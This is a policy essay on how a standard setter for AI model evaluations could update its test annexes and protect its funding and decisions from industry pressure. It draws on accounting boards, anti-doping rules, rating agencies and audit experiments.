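A standard setter can avoid much of this problem by putting the parts that go out of date quickly into an annex. The main text would hold the rules on method and disclosure, such as the number of attempts at each task. Those rules should suit a model released in 2030 about as well as one released today. The annex would name the current tasks, the tools testers must give the model, and the minimum effort they must make to draw out its abilities.

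The World Anti-Doping Agency, a private foundation funded jointly by governments and the Olympic movement, revises its code about every six years but updates its list of banned substances at least once a year. The list also covers many drugs similar to the ones it names, so altering a molecule doesn't always get around the ban. An annex to an AI evaluation standard could similarly require testers to use any newly published attack method that meets a stated description, even before the standard's next edition.

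The law has to permit the annex to change. Recognition like FASB's would make this fairly easy, because it covers the board's future standards. Under the AI Act, companies using a revised annex could not rely on the presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it. Moving the tests into a separate document wouldn't help, because a standard cannot cover a legal requirement merely by referring to another standard. A US agency that had incorporated the standard by reference would have to amend its regulation to adopt the revised annex.

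FASB has a faster route for urgent questions. Since 1984 its Emerging Issues Task Force, which includes auditors, company accountants and investors, has worked out how existing rules apply to new kinds of transaction. If nearly all its members agree on an answer, FASB's board decides whether to ratify it. An AI board could use a similar group to decide, for example, whether a model must be retested when it gains the ability to run other models. The members would know the subject well, but many would work for companies affected by their decisions.

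Guidance issued quickly can also stay in use too long. Around 1990, the task force's guidance on certain leasing deals led accountants to let a sponsor leave a special-purpose company off its balance sheet only if outside investors had put in at least 3%. Accountants came to apply this test to deals of all kinds, and Enron used it to keep debts out of its accounts. FASB replaced the test only in January 2003, after Enron collapsed.

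An expiry date would force someone to reconsider the figures in a standard. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, which is too long for a test that models might master in less than two. An AI annex could expire after 12 months unless the standard setter renewed it. If expiry left developers with no test to run, they would gain by blocking the renewal. Requiring them to pay for a full outside evaluation after expiry would give them a reason to help finish the new annex on time.

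Revising the annex every quarter would keep it more current, but a European public enquiry takes 12 of the 13 weeks in a quarter, which leaves too little time for an ordinary enquiry on each revision. Small developers would also struggle to keep up, and scores from March and September would not be comparable unless testers ran some of the same models on both sets of tasks. A yearly revision, with emergency changes when questions leak or every leading model solves them, seems more practical.

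### Who approves the annex

Changing the tasks can matter as much as changing the limit. Suppose the standard requires extra safeguards for models that solve more than 25% of its hacking tasks, and a model solves 21 of 60, or 35%. If a new annex replaces ten of the tasks it solves with ten that it can't, the model scores 11 out of 60, or 18%, and no longer needs the extra safeguards, even though the limit in the main text is still 25%.

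Ordinary consultation can't catch this because the tasks have to stay secret. The anti-doping code goes further and bars athletes from challenging a substance's place on the list. That may be tolerable for a list everyone can read, but an AI standard setter would need some other check on tasks the public never sees.

The standard setter could limit what the fast track can change. It could replace tasks quickly, but changes to the number of attempts, the elicitation rules or the limit would go through full public consultation. Before replacing any tasks, it would run several existing models on the old and new tasks and publish both sets of scores. If the models scored much lower on the new tasks, that change would also go to consultation. This would not catch every bias, since the new tasks could be equally hard for today's models but easier for one that a developer is about to release.

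The final approval should come from people with no stake in the scores. Government testers with access to the new tasks would check them first. Following FASB's model, the paid board would then vote in public on a description of the tasks, and the regulator could have 30 days to refuse. In an emergency the annex could apply at once, but unlike JTC 21's shortcut, it would lapse after six months unless the board confirmed it after consultation.

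Developers are often the first to notice that a task is broken or that its answer has leaked, so they should be able to ask for a review. Independent testers should be able to ask for one too, but neither group should vote on the replacement. Someone also has to pay for new tasks every year, and a standard setter that relies on developers for the money may find it hard to make the tasks more difficult.

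## Who pays the standard setter

A payer has power over a standard setter if it can stop paying and the standard setter can't easily replace the money. In early 2001 the foundation behind the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) asked Enron for a donation. In an email that a US senator released the next year, Enron's lead auditor reported that an Enron executive wanted to know whether donating would bring formal or informal access to the standard-setting process. Enron collapsed without donating, so the email shows only what one possible donor hoped to buy. But the US standard setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), relied partly on similar donations at the time, and Congress replaced them with a compulsory charge in July 2002.

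### The accounting support fee

Under section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies that issue securities pay FASB an annual accounting support fee. The trustees of FASB's parent foundation approve a budget each November and send it to the SEC, which checks that the fee is consistent with the Act. Total fees may not exceed the expenses that the Act allows FASB to recover. The PCAOB, which supervises audit firms, collects FASB's fee together with its own.

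The PCAOB divides the fee among companies in proportion to their market value. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies pay if their shares were worth more than $75 million on average over the previous year. For investment funds, the threshold is $500 million, and only a tenth of a fund's value counts toward its share.

FASB's budget for 2026 is $55.3 million. CFO Dive reports that its support fee fell 11% from $32.8 million in 2025, which makes it about $29 million. If the payers are together worth $60 trillion, a company worth $6 billion would pay a ten-thousandth of the fee, or about $2,900. A fund of the same size would pay about $290, and a company worth $3 trillion would pay about $1.5 million. In 2024, when the fee was higher, 8,706 companies paid an average of about $4,900 each.

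The fee now covers just over half of the budget, although section 109 makes the whole budget payable from it. The board may also earn money in other ways, such as selling publications, if the SEC judges that this does not endanger the board's actual or perceived independence. FASB's parent foundation has told the SEC that it accepts no contributions from the accounting profession, according to the SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025).

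A company that dislikes a new accounting standard can't punish FASB by withholding its share of the fee. Late payers owe interest at 6% a year, and an auditor generally may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company with an overdue fee. The PCAOB makes exceptions, including one that lets a company meet an urgent filing deadline, but a listed company can't go without audited accounts for long. Even the $3 trillion company in the example, which pays 5% of the fee, can't use its size as leverage.

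The levy does give the regulator that reviews it power over the standard setter. The SEC's power is clearest over the PCAOB, whose budget it must approve. In January 2026 it approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes SEC chair Paul Atkins as saying that the PCAOB's support fee "functions as a tax" on public companies. CFO Dive reports that some observers saw the cut as an attempt to constrain the PCAOB's enforcement work. FASB's smaller reduction looks more like ordinary cost-cutting, and its foundation called the new budget appropriate. But a regulator could use its review of the fee to slow FASB down.

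The White House has some influence as well. Its budget office decided that FASB's spending of the 2025 fee was subject to automatic cuts under a 2011 federal spending law, even though FASB is private and companies supply the money. A legislature that creates a levy for an AI standard setter would need to exempt the levy explicitly to avoid such cuts.

### Gifts to the international accounting boards

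More than 140 jurisdictions use the IASB's standards, but it cannot tax anyone. Its parent, the IFRS Foundation, also runs a newer board for sustainability reporting, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). According to its accounts, the foundation had an income of £66.1 million in 2025, of which £39.6 million came from voluntary contributions and most of the rest from licences to use its standards and related material.

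The contributors include governments, stock exchanges, charities, companies and audit firms. Some governments raise their voluntary contribution through a national levy, so a company may have to pay even though its country can stop contributing. Each of the four largest audit firms gave $865,652 directly, or about 1% of the foundation's income. The firms also pay the foundation for licences, and several of their national firms gave separately. Their direct gifts are a much smaller share of income than the largest company's share of the levy in the FASB example. But the audit firms are free to stop giving, so providing 1% of a voluntary budget can bring more influence than providing 5% of a compulsory one.

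Voluntary funding also lets countries use the standards without paying for them. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Trustees discuss strategic priorities transformation programme* (2025), just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require the IASB's standards help to fund it. The foundation wants a "fair share" model in which those who benefit contribute, but it can't compel them. It cut its staff from 369 to 321 in 2025 and ranked funding as its greatest risk. Lugo's *Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that some jurisdictions have reduced or stopped their contributions, and that both of the foundation's boards will shrink from 14 members to 10 by 2027.

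Donors can choose which of the two boards their money supports. In 2025, charities gave £6.6 million for sustainability standards and £40,000 for accounting standards. The accounting board ran a deficit of £1.4 million that year, while the sustainability board had a surplus of £2.5 million. Donors influenced which subjects had enough money, though this doesn't show that any donor changed a standard. Several of the American charities work on climate change and would have had little reason to pay for rules on leases. An AI standard setter that relied on charities could similarly have plenty of money for testing biological weapons risks and little for testing fraud risks.

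SEC chair Paul Atkins objected to this arrangement in September 2025. He warned that if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", the SEC might reconsider letting foreign companies use IASB standards without reconciling their figures to FASB standards, according to Thomson Reuters' *Chair Paul Atkins SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies Use of Global Accounting*. In December his chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, repeated that the foundation's expansion must not divert it from funding the IASB. Foreign companies listed in the United States were then worth more than $14 trillion, and those using IASB standards made up about three-quarters of that value, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025).

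The threat shows that a regulator can put financial pressure on a body it does not fund. The foundation lists no US government agency among its American contributors for 2025. The SEC's power comes from recognizing the standards, which gives companies and other countries a reason to pay for them. Its concern about the IASB's finances is reasonable, but the Trump administration was also dismantling American sustainability policies at the time. A demand for sound funding can therefore also pressure a standard setter to drop a subject the regulator dislikes.

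In August 2026, the IFRS Foundation approved separate five-year funding plans for its two boards (*Trustees announce five year plan*, 2026). Donors have committed money to the sustainability board through 2031, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB*. A donor who has promised five years of money can't easily withdraw it over one draft standard, which gives the board time.

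International auditing standards rely much more on money from the people who must follow them. Hohl told a conference that accounting firms and their profession pay over 90% of the cost of the two boards that write international auditing and ethics standards. Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards* reports his concern that the profession would put its own interests first. The public body that oversees the two boards is short of money. IFAC (2026), the accountancy profession's global federation, agrees that the system needs money from elsewhere. In the same sentence of its strategic plan, it asks for future standards to reflect "the voice of the practitioner", so it still wants the profession to have influence if others pay more of the cost.

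### Member fees, sales and borrowed experts

CEN and CENELEC receive fees from their national members and grants from the EU. They leave sales of standards to these members, which use the income to pay for their own work and their membership fees. ISO also charges its national members fees, but it sells standards itself and collects royalties when members sell them.

A 2012 law on standardisation allows the EU to pay for central secretariats, translation and work on the standards it has requested. The Commission could use these grants to press for faster or more suitable work, but it could not replace the whole system if the national bodies stopped cooperating. The EU also funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses in the committees. Without that money, few of them could send an expert to years of meetings. This funding also makes groups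 that criticise the Commission's standards policy partly dependent on the Commission for their budgets.

A standard setter funded by sales doesn't depend much on any single customer, because thousands of companies buy standards. But it has a financial reason to write standards that many companies will buy. A management-system standard can sell well, since any company that wants a certificate needs a copy. Some national bodies, including Britain's BSI, also sell the certification. A standard for testing the most capable AI models would have few buyers. If 200 organisations bought it for €200 each, the revenue would be €40,000, which is less than it costs to employ one specialist for a year. The standard setter also couldn't sell the hidden test tasks, because revealing them would spoil the test.

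The largest contribution may be the experts' time, which their employers donate and which never passes through the standards bodies' accounts. If a committee has 40 experts who each give 30 days a year, and a day of their time is worth €1,000, their employers are donating €1.2 million a year. A company that withdraws its engineer because it dislikes a draft also loses its voice in the committee, so most companies have more to gain by staying. The threat to withdraw is stronger if the engineer is the only committee member who knows how to carry out a particular test. The committee would then have to weaken the clause on that test, leave it out or find money for a replacement.

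### Public.Resource.Org and free access

Income from sales depends on keeping standards behind a paywall, which is hard to defend when they have legal effects. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes laws and standards online, and the Irish non-profit Right to Know asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on testing for nickel released from coated objects. The Commission refused because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which claim copyright in the texts. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

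The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. The court also found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people may need to read a standard to find out whether a product or service meets the law's requirements. It therefore annulled the Commission's refusal.

The court ruled on the right to obtain documents from an EU institution. It did not abolish copyright in harmonised standards, although its advocate general had argued in a non-binding opinion that they should not have it. A person can now ask the Commission for a harmonised standard without paying, but has no general right to republish it. The same reasoning applies to EN 18286, now that the Commission has cited it under the AI Act.

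Sales should fall less than the standards bodies fear, at least at first. Most European standards are not harmonised, and national bodies can keep selling those. Many companies also buy collections, updates and licences to share a text among their staff, and a single copy from the Commission doesn't replace these. Sales will fall most for standards that people buy once to look up a legal requirement, and these have the strongest case for free access.

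ISO and IEC stand to lose more, because many harmonised standards reproduce international ones word for word, so a free European copy could replace a sale in Canada or Japan. In December 2024 the two organisations asked the General Court to annul a Commission decision to release standards based on their work. If free access spreads, governments or companies will have to pay more of the drafting costs, or the bodies will have to produce fewer standards. FASB faces less of this problem, because the support fee pays for much of its work and its standards are free to read online.

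### Money from Congress

NIST depends mainly on money that Congress approves each year. For the 2026 budget year Congress gave it about $1.8 billion, including money for building work and grants for local projects. The White House had proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million. Only a small part of the total goes to AI safety. Congress first funded NIST's AI centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 budget, with up to $10 million. That is less than a fifth of what FASB will spend in 2026, though the centre can also draw on other NIST staff.

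Elected officials can withhold NIST's funding, though AI developers cannot, and the officials need not say which guidance displeased them. Because Congress approves the money each year, NIST also has trouble promising a specialist five years of work, which matters when the specialist has an offer from a developer. A small budget also makes NIST more dependent on the access that developers voluntarily give it, because it cannot afford to run thousands of tests on a model.

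### Evidence that payment affects findings

The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different system.

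Under those rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how well their readings matched these back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit at factories whose true emissions were higher. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference was not simply due to more honest people taking the new jobs. The factories responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

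The package worked in the experiment, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors out of a central fund. The prospect of a back-check gives auditors a reason to be honest even if the factory pays them, and centrally paid auditors may still be careless if nobody checks their work. A government that copies only the central fund should therefore expect a smaller effect than 80%, and might see very little.

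A change in the bond market isolates the effect of who pays somewhat better. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Measuring S&P's ratings against Moody's ratings of the same bonds helps rule out the possibility that S&P's ratings rose only because borrowers had become safer.

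S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that would bring larger fees or had lower credit quality, where it had more reason to please the issuer. The switch was not random, and S&P may have changed other practices that year, but a general change of method would not obviously favour bonds with larger fees. Competition among rating agencies may also have contributed, since an issuer can take its business elsewhere.

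Both studies concern verifiers, not standard setters. A factory that gets a false reading keeps the whole benefit, and the auditor knows which client it is pleasing. But a standard applies to many companies, some of which want it to be strict. A chemical manufacturer with modern filters, for example, may welcome a low emissions limit that its rivals can't meet. Any company that spent money to weaken a standard would also share the gain with competitors that spent nothing.

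That protection is much weaker when there are few companies. If five developers sell nearly all the most capable models and all of them would save money under an easier test, each can expect a large part of the benefit. They also know one another well enough to coordinate. The Gujarat and S&P results therefore support rules against letting developers choose and pay their own testers. They give weaker, indirect support for keeping developers' money away from the people who write the standard. One American proposal would bar industry from funding the writing of specifications, which goes further than either study alone supports.

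### Five developers and one budget

Suppose an AI standard setter needs $50 million a year, a little less than FASB. One company's refusal to pay would cut its income by 0.02% if 5,000 companies each paid $10,000, but by 20% if five developers each paid $10 million. In the second case, the standard setter would probably have to dismiss staff. A developer objecting to a draft standard would not need to mention the money, because everyone at the standard setter would know how much income they could lose.

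Making the five payments compulsory removes this threat, but developers can still merge, go bankrupt or move their operations abroad. FASB's formula divides a fixed total, so when one payer leaves, the others make up the difference. With 5,000 payers, one departure raises each remaining bill by $2, but with five it raises each from $10 million to $12.5 million, which gives the other four developers good reason to lobby for a smaller budget. A developer that challenges the levy in court may also hold up a fifth of the money for years, even if it eventually loses.

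| Source of the $50 million | Who can reduce it | Developers' remaining lever |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from five developers | Any of the five | Stopping payment |
| Compulsory levy on five developers | The legislature or the regulator that reviews the levy | Lawsuits, lobbying over the total, or leaving the country |
| Compulsory levy on thousands of companies | The legislature or the regulator that reviews the levy | Lobbying through trade associations |
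| Endowment | Nobody directly, though its value can fall | Conditions attached before they pay |
| Public money | The legislature and, in part, the administration | Lobbying over the agency's budget |
| Fees for market access | The body that sets the fees and its regulator | Collective pressure over cost, or moving to a rival body if the law allows one |

A legislature could spread the charge across thousands of payers by collecting it from the companies that use AI. If 5,000 businesses together spent $20 billion a year on the most capable models, a charge of 0.25% would raise the $50 million. The easiest arrangement would be for developers to collect the charge from customers and pass it on, as shops do with sales tax. The law would then have to treat the money as the standard setter's from the moment the customer paid, or the five developers would control it again. Customers have their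 own bias, because they want cheap and capable models. But a hospital and a bank are less likely than five developers to agree on how to weaken a test of hacking ability.

An endowment, a fund that the standard setter invests and draws on each year, would end its need for annual payments. At a yearly payout of 4%, a $50 million budget needs an endowment of $1.25 billion, or $250 million from each of five developers. Once the developers had paid, none could threaten to stop. They could still try to influence the founding documents and the choice of first trustees, so the law should settle both before any money arrives. The endowment would also have to avoid shares in AI developers and their main suppliers, which rules out funds that track the whole market.

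An endowment may not keep up with costs. If the cost of testing rose by 10% a year and the payout by 3%, the endowment would cover less than two-thirds of the budget after seven years. The standard setter would then have to ask somebody for more money. An endowed board that had come under industry influence would also be hard to correct, because no public authority could cut its income. The law would have to give the regulator some other power, such as withdrawing recognition.

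A smaller reserve provides part of the same protection. The IFRS Foundation ended 2025 with reserves of £49 million, about nine months of operating costs. It calculated that, even without cutting costs, it would run out of cash by June 2027 only if its income fell by about 57%. For the AI standard setter, a reserve of $30 million would cover one developer's missing payments for three years. That is long enough for the standard setter to finish a disputed standard and for a court to hear a case about the unpaid bill.

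Public money makes most sense for work that nobody should be able to buy, such as writing hidden tasks and checking whether a new set of tasks is easier than the old one. Appropriating the money for several years at a time would reduce the risk that a president or a committee chair uses the annual budget to punish a particular finding, though legislators could still change their minds. The government may also have reason to prefer an easy test if it wants to use the most capable models itself.

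Fees tied to market access are the easiest to enforce, since a company that doesn't pay can't sell. In the United States, most stockbrokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, the private body that regulates them, and pay its fees. FINRA gave its member firms two rebates totalling $150 million in 2025, according to FINRA (2026), and said it might consider more rebates or lower fees. Returning surplus money can be good management, and it doesn't show that FINRA relaxed any rule. But a body funded by its members will hear from them regularly about cost, and the investors it protects have no similar reason to contact it because they aren't billed.

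The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for new medicines. Drug companies pay fees when they apply for approval, and Congress has to renew the system every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over how quickly it should review applications. The companies together therefore influence what the agency promises in return for the money, although none of them can buy an approval. An AI law could avoid such a bargain by setting the fee formula permanently and giving developers no say in the standard setter's targets.

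The standard setter should also avoid charging for each model tested. If it earned $1 million per test, it would lose income whenever its own rules led developers to release fewer models. Fines would also be a poor source of income, because they would shrink when companies followed the rules. Sarbanes-Oxley sends the penalties that the PCAOB collects to scholarships for accounting students, so the PCAOB doesn't gain by punishing more firms. A flat annual charge avoids both problems because it doesn't vary with the number of tests or violations.

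The size of the budget matters as well as its source. The IFRS Foundation spends an average of £517,000 a year on each ordinary board member, including benefits and employer taxes, and a leading AI researcher may expect more. The AI board would also have to buy computing time and pay people to build tasks. If a legislature protects the board's income but sets it too low, developers can make up the shortfall with free computing credits, early access to models and engineers on loan. The accounts would not show these as contributions, but a developer could withdraw any of them soon after seeing a draft it disliked.

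## How industry influences standards

Guaranteed income protects a standard setter from pressure by donors, but companies have other ways to influence its standards. They can send engineers to meetings, supply facts that nobody else has, employ people who later join the board, and persuade legislators to overrule the standard setter. Critics of the AI Act's standards mostly cite companies' attendance at meetings, but the evidence that attendance affects standards is weak. The best-documented cases of industry influence are those involving legislators.

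### Who attends

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to find out who writes the AI Act's standards. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the members of JTC 21, the committee responsible, and its secretariat did not answer a request for one. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who said they took part, or whose colleagues said so. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

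Corporate Europe Observatory's online search for members of JTC 21 missed at least a quarter of the committee, which the European Commission said had more than 200 members. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. But consultants have more to gain than ministry officials from advertising a seat, because it can win them clients, so the search may have overstated consultants' share of the committee.

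A JTC 21 task group surveyed the committee's experts in March 2025. The European Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, because many consultants could have described themselves as independent. Without consultants, Corporate Europe Observatory's corporate total would have been 38% instead of 55%. The task group put its results on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many experts replied or what they meant by "independent".

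Consultants who help write standards don't have to say publicly whom they represent. People inside the process told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to join national committees in countries where the companies have no office. One expert described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions in a meeting and said that they "all have the same line manager". Most of these accounts are anonymous, and some come from people who wanted stricter standards. A public register of committee members' employers and clients would show whether the accounts are accurate.

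The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended the committee's openness by pointing to CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, which is presented at the start of each meeting. But under that code, participants should not reveal other attendees' identities or employers without consent. CEN and CENELEC later said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website and a newsletter.

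Industry's share seems to be larger in the national committees, which decide how countries vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies supplied more than half the members of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. The consumer organisation ANEC says of standards in general that consumer and other public-interest representation is still limited in many national committees (CEN-CENELEC, *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*).

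Public-interest groups are more visible at the European level. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They included representatives of consumers, trade unions, small businesses, equality bodies and children's rights groups. ANEC has experts in every working group, and an organisation for small businesses chairs the working group that wrote the quality management standard. But the EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all European standards, from toys to AI, so it can't match a large company's staff on every draft.

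Companies that attend standards meetings do not all have the same influence. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in several countries and industries about international standard setting. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), they report that a company's influence depended heavily on its national standards system. Companies did better when their national body told them early about new projects and then presented one position abroad. In ISO and IEC, this favoured European companies over American ones, despite the size of the American economy, because the many competing American standards organisations found it harder to agree on one position.

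The survey relied on companies' own accounts of their success, and it predates today's AI committees. It also compared companies with one another, so it can't show how much influence consumers had. The results do suggest why an American developer would join several European national bodies, because it would gain the European system's advantages in addition to its own country's delegation.

A company can hold a strong position in a standards committee and still lose, as happened with ISO/IEC 42001. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that a Microsoft employee edited the standard and also became the editor of JTC 21's corresponding project. An expert on both committees said that American interests and large technology companies pushed hard to use the standard for the AI Act. The Commission rejected it, partly because it treats risk as risk to the organisation. A company selling recruitment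 software could therefore weigh the harm to wrongly rejected applicants against its own lost profit.

The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and some of its interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay. Legislators postponed the high-risk obligations partly because the standards were late, and companies benefited. But honest disagreement over the first standard of its kind could also have caused the delay, and nobody has published evidence that a company planned it.

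### Information that only companies hold

The Commission requires members of its own expert groups to declare that they have no conflict of interest. When Corporate Europe Observatory proposed similar rules for JTC 21, the Commission replied that such rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of "much needed technical industry expertise". Its officials said at the Copenhagen meeting that a shortage of technical expertise had caused much of the delay.

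Industry's technical expertise is a good reason to invite it onto standards committees, but it also gives industry power over them. If only three people on a committee know how to run a certain test, and all three work for developers, the other members can't easily tell a practical objection from a self-interested one. The committee may follow bad advice even if no one has pressured it.

Companies also often have a text ready when a project starts. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies submit their internal policies as contributions to an empty first draft. A company spends less on complying with a standard that is close to its existing policy. Seven of the ISO/IEC projects relevant to JTC 21 named an editor, and six of those editors came from companies, though this may only reflect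 who volunteers for tedious work. Few hospitals or trade unions have a ready-made policy on testing AI, although a draft from one of them would also be biased.

Researchers have trouble measuring how much the information companies supply influences standards, because minutes rarely record which facts changed a committee's decision. A standard setter can still check many of those facts. Suppose a developer says that ten attempts at each of 60 hacking tasks would cost too much. If one attempt costs $200 in computing time, one attempt at every task costs $12,000 and ten attempts at every task cost $120,000. A small company might struggle to pay the difference, but a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would not. A board with its own testers could measure the cost, or it could ask the developer for invoices and have an outside engineer review them. A volunteer committee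 with no budget has to rely on someone else's estimate.

### Members' careers

Former auditors have held many seats on FASB, so their influence is an obvious worry. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, tested whether members' backgrounds predicted what the board proposed. They examined 149 draft standards issued between 1973 and 2007 and the careers of all 39 FASB members and 41 SEC commissioners who served in those years.

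The researchers judged the draft accounting standards using 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms, rather than their own opinions. They looked for statements that a draft would make accounts more relevant (more useful for investors' decisions) or less reliable (harder to verify). They assumed that auditors would raise important points early, so they scored each letter as 1 minus the fraction of its words that came before the first such statement, or zero if it made none. For example, a 1,000-word letter that first warned about reliability after 200 words scored 0.8.

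Boards with more members from investment banking and investment management proposed standards that auditors considered more relevant but less reliable. When the share of such members rose by one standard deviation, the score for lost reliability rose by about 0.05 on a scale that runs to 1. That is about 74% of the average score, which was only 0.07 because most of the auditors' letters didn't warn of lost reliability. A background in auditing, which about 40% of members had, made no detectable difference.

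Auditors have their own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits over figures they can't verify. Allen and Ramanna therefore had two experienced research assistants, who did not know the purpose of the study, assess the drafts separately. The result for board members with financial backgrounds held. It also held when Allen and Ramanna removed any one member from the data, so no single member accounted for it.

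FASB had no members from financial services until about the mid-1990s, but by 2007 people from that industry held just under 30% of the seats. Over the same period, the board increasingly asked companies to report assets at fair value, an estimate of what they would sell for today. The new members may have caused this shift, or the growth of finance may have led the trustees to appoint them and investors to demand fair values. Allen and Ramanna say their design can't separate these explanations, and that special interests could have influenced the appointments.

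A member's old profession can shape a standard without benefiting a former employer. Banks, which many people would class as "finance", fiercely opposed fair value accounting when the market prices of their assets collapsed in 2008. The study is therefore better evidence that professional habits affect standards than that members do favours for their industry. Trustees could reduce the influence of professional habits by appointing people from several professions. Banning shareholdings or requiring a waiting period before members take a new job would do more to prevent favours.

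### Asking legislators to overrule the board

Companies that fail to persuade a standard setter can ask politicians to put pressure on it. The clearest example is FASB's attempt to change the accounting for stock options in the 1990s. A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. An executive with options on 10,000 shares at $50 can gain $300,000 if the price rises to $80. Options were plainly a form of pay, but companies usually recorded no expense for those granted at the market price.

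In 1993 FASB proposed that companies estimate the value of stock options when granting them and deduct it from profits. FASB received more than 1,700 comment letters, most of them opposing the proposal. Technology companies said the rule would hurt young businesses that couldn't afford high salaries, and that nobody could value the options reliably. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding resolution against the proposal. Senator Joseph Lieberman then introduced a bill that would have required the SEC to approve every new FASB standard.

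FASB gave in to pressure in December 1994 and dropped its plan to require companies to deduct the value of stock options from profits. Its 1995 standard recommended the deduction but let companies disclose the value in a footnote instead, and nearly all of them did. The board wrote in the standard that it chose disclosure to end a divisive debate, not because it considered disclosure the best accounting.

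After the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, FASB tried again to make companies deduct the value of employee stock options from profits. In July 2004 the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the expense to options held by a company's five highest-paid executives. The Senate did not take up the bill, and FASB issued its requirement in December. By then the board had income from a compulsory fee, which may have helped it resist the pressure. But its opponents were also much weaker than in 1994. Several hundred companies had started to report the expense voluntarily, and the international accounting board had issued a similar rule.

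### Goodwill and a rewritten proposal

Companies lost their original argument in the dispute over goodwill but gained a flexible rule instead. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its net assets, which are its identifiable assets minus its debts. If the buyer pays $100 million for a company with net assets of $60 million, the goodwill is $40 million. Before 2001, a buyer using the "purchase" method deducted goodwill from its profits over as many as 40 years. Under the other method, "pooling", the two companies combined their books, so there was no goodwill to deduct from later profits.

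The SEC complained that companies were designing mergers to qualify for pooling. In September 1999 FASB proposed abolishing pooling and requiring companies to write off all goodwill over at most 20 years. About 60% of the companies that commented opposed ending pooling. CFO's *The Politics of Pooling* (2000) describes a Senate hearing at which the chief financial officer of Medtronic, a maker of medical devices, warned that the change could shorten the lives of "tens of thousands of patients". FASB's chairman, Edmund Jenkins, was outnumbered at the hearing. In October 2000 several members of the House introduced a bill to delay the change, and 13 senators wrote to FASB asking it to wait.

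FASB published a revised proposal in February 2001 that still abolished pooling but dropped the yearly charge. Companies would reduce goodwill only if they found that it had lost value (called "impairment" in accounting). Investment banks, audit firms and companies including Cisco had suggested this approach in meetings with the board.

Ramanna (2007), in *The Implications of Unverifiable Fair-Value Accounting*, traced the pressure through both drafts. He identified 43 members of Congress who had taken the companies' side on pooling. On average, they received 13.4% of their political committee money from committees linked to pro-pooling companies and trade groups, compared with 8.9% for other members. The link remained after he controlled for ideology and membership of the relevant congressional committees. He thinks it more likely that companies already supported politicians who were their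 allies than that the money bought positions on pooling.

He then found that 18 of the 31 pro-pooling companies that also commented on the revised draft backed the version of the impairment test closest to the final rule, compared with 8 of the 21 anti-pooling companies. Support was also stronger among companies that would have more room for judgement under the rule, such as those with several large business units.

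An example shows the room for judgement. Suppose the buyer assigns the $40 million of goodwill to a business unit that is worth $300 million and has a book value of $200 million. The acquired business then loses $50 million of its value. The whole unit is still worth $250 million, more than its book value, so under the 2001 rule the company reports no impairment. The managers overpaid, but they avoid the $2 million charge they would have reported every year under the earlier rule.

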